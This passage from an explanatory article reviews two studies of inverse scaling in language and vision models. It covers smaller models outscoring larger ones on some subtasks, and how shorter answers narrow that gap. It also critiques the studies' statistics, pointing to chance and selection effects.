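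*On the Limits of Scale* has a much larger version of the problem, because it searches for declines in thousands of comparisons. It tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images, divided into subtasks such as jigsaws and organic chemistry. Within each family, it compared every smaller model with every larger one on each subtask that had at least 20 questions. It counted a case of inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least five more questions right.

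The smaller model was ahead by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead by at least that much in 5,000. Many of the 375 cases could be luck. On graph theory, for example, the Qwen model with 2 billion parameters got 15 questions right that the one with 4 billion missed, and the larger model got 10 right that the smaller one missed. If two equally good models disagreed on 25 questions, the smaller would get at least 15 of them right about 21% of the time.

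Other cases are very unlikely to be luck. On a jigsaw task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better in 45 of the 54 cases where its result differed from that of a 30-billion-parameter model. This would happen less than once in a million times if the two models were equally good. After correcting for all 10,434 comparisons, the researchers found 16 statistically significant cases in which the smaller model was better and 2,478 in which the larger one was. Thirteen subtasks also showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, which is further evidence that some of the declines are real.

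Even the real declines may have little to do with parameter count. Models in the same family can differ in their training data, their post-training and the component that processes images. The larger model in the jigsaw example is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the smaller model uses. Excluding all mixture-of-experts models left 193 cases. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Most of the declines are therefore dips between neighbouring sizes, with little sign of a steady fall.

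The researchers also retested all 375 cases with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. In 96 cases (25.6%) it still led by at least five questions, and in 101 the larger model moved ahead. Part of the change came from the smaller models, whose scores fell in 251 cases. The leads lasted more often in tests of visual perception than in university-level subjects, perhaps because written reasoning can't correct a detail the model has misread in the image.

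### Shorter answers

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, proposes that large models sometimes do worse because they write too much. He tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more, scoring 66.1% against 41.5%. The larger models did better on 715 problems.

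Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small models and four large ones, with and without an instruction to keep the answer short. The limit was 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Two of the four large models had 32 and 67 billion parameters, below his original threshold of 70 billion for a large model.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on length | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
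| Short answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

On the mathematics problems, a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones. On the harder science problems, a 27.3-point lead for the small models became a 15.9-point lead for the large ones. These two reversals come from only 13 and 11 problems, respectively. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

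Hakim concludes that long answers cause the errors. But he chose the problems because the large models had done badly on them, so the gap might have shrunk after any change of prompt. Suppose a small model and a large model each get 70% of 1,000 questions right, independently of each other. The small model will be right and the large one wrong on about 210 questions, a gap of 100 percentage points on that subset. If a new prompt only changed which questions each model got right, both would score about 70% on those 210, and the gap would disappear even though neither model had improved.

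Real models give many of the same answers under different prompts, so the effect would be smaller than this. It could still explain part of the 26-point rise in the large models' accuracy. It could even produce the two reversals, because large models usually do better and a fresh test would tend to restore their lead. It may also explain part of the change in the image study when the models reasoned step by step.

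Some of the evidence points to answer length. The large models' answers to these problems averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the small models'. If luck had caused all the gaps, the gap on reading comprehension should have shrunk too. Even if length is responsible, shorter answers may help by making it easier for the scoring software to find the final answer, without improving the model's reasoning.

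Hakim checked whether the models had memorised the test questions, but memorisation is a separate problem from selection. Testing the models with both prompts on all 1,485 problems would show whether short answers help large models in general, or only on problems picked because those models had failed them.
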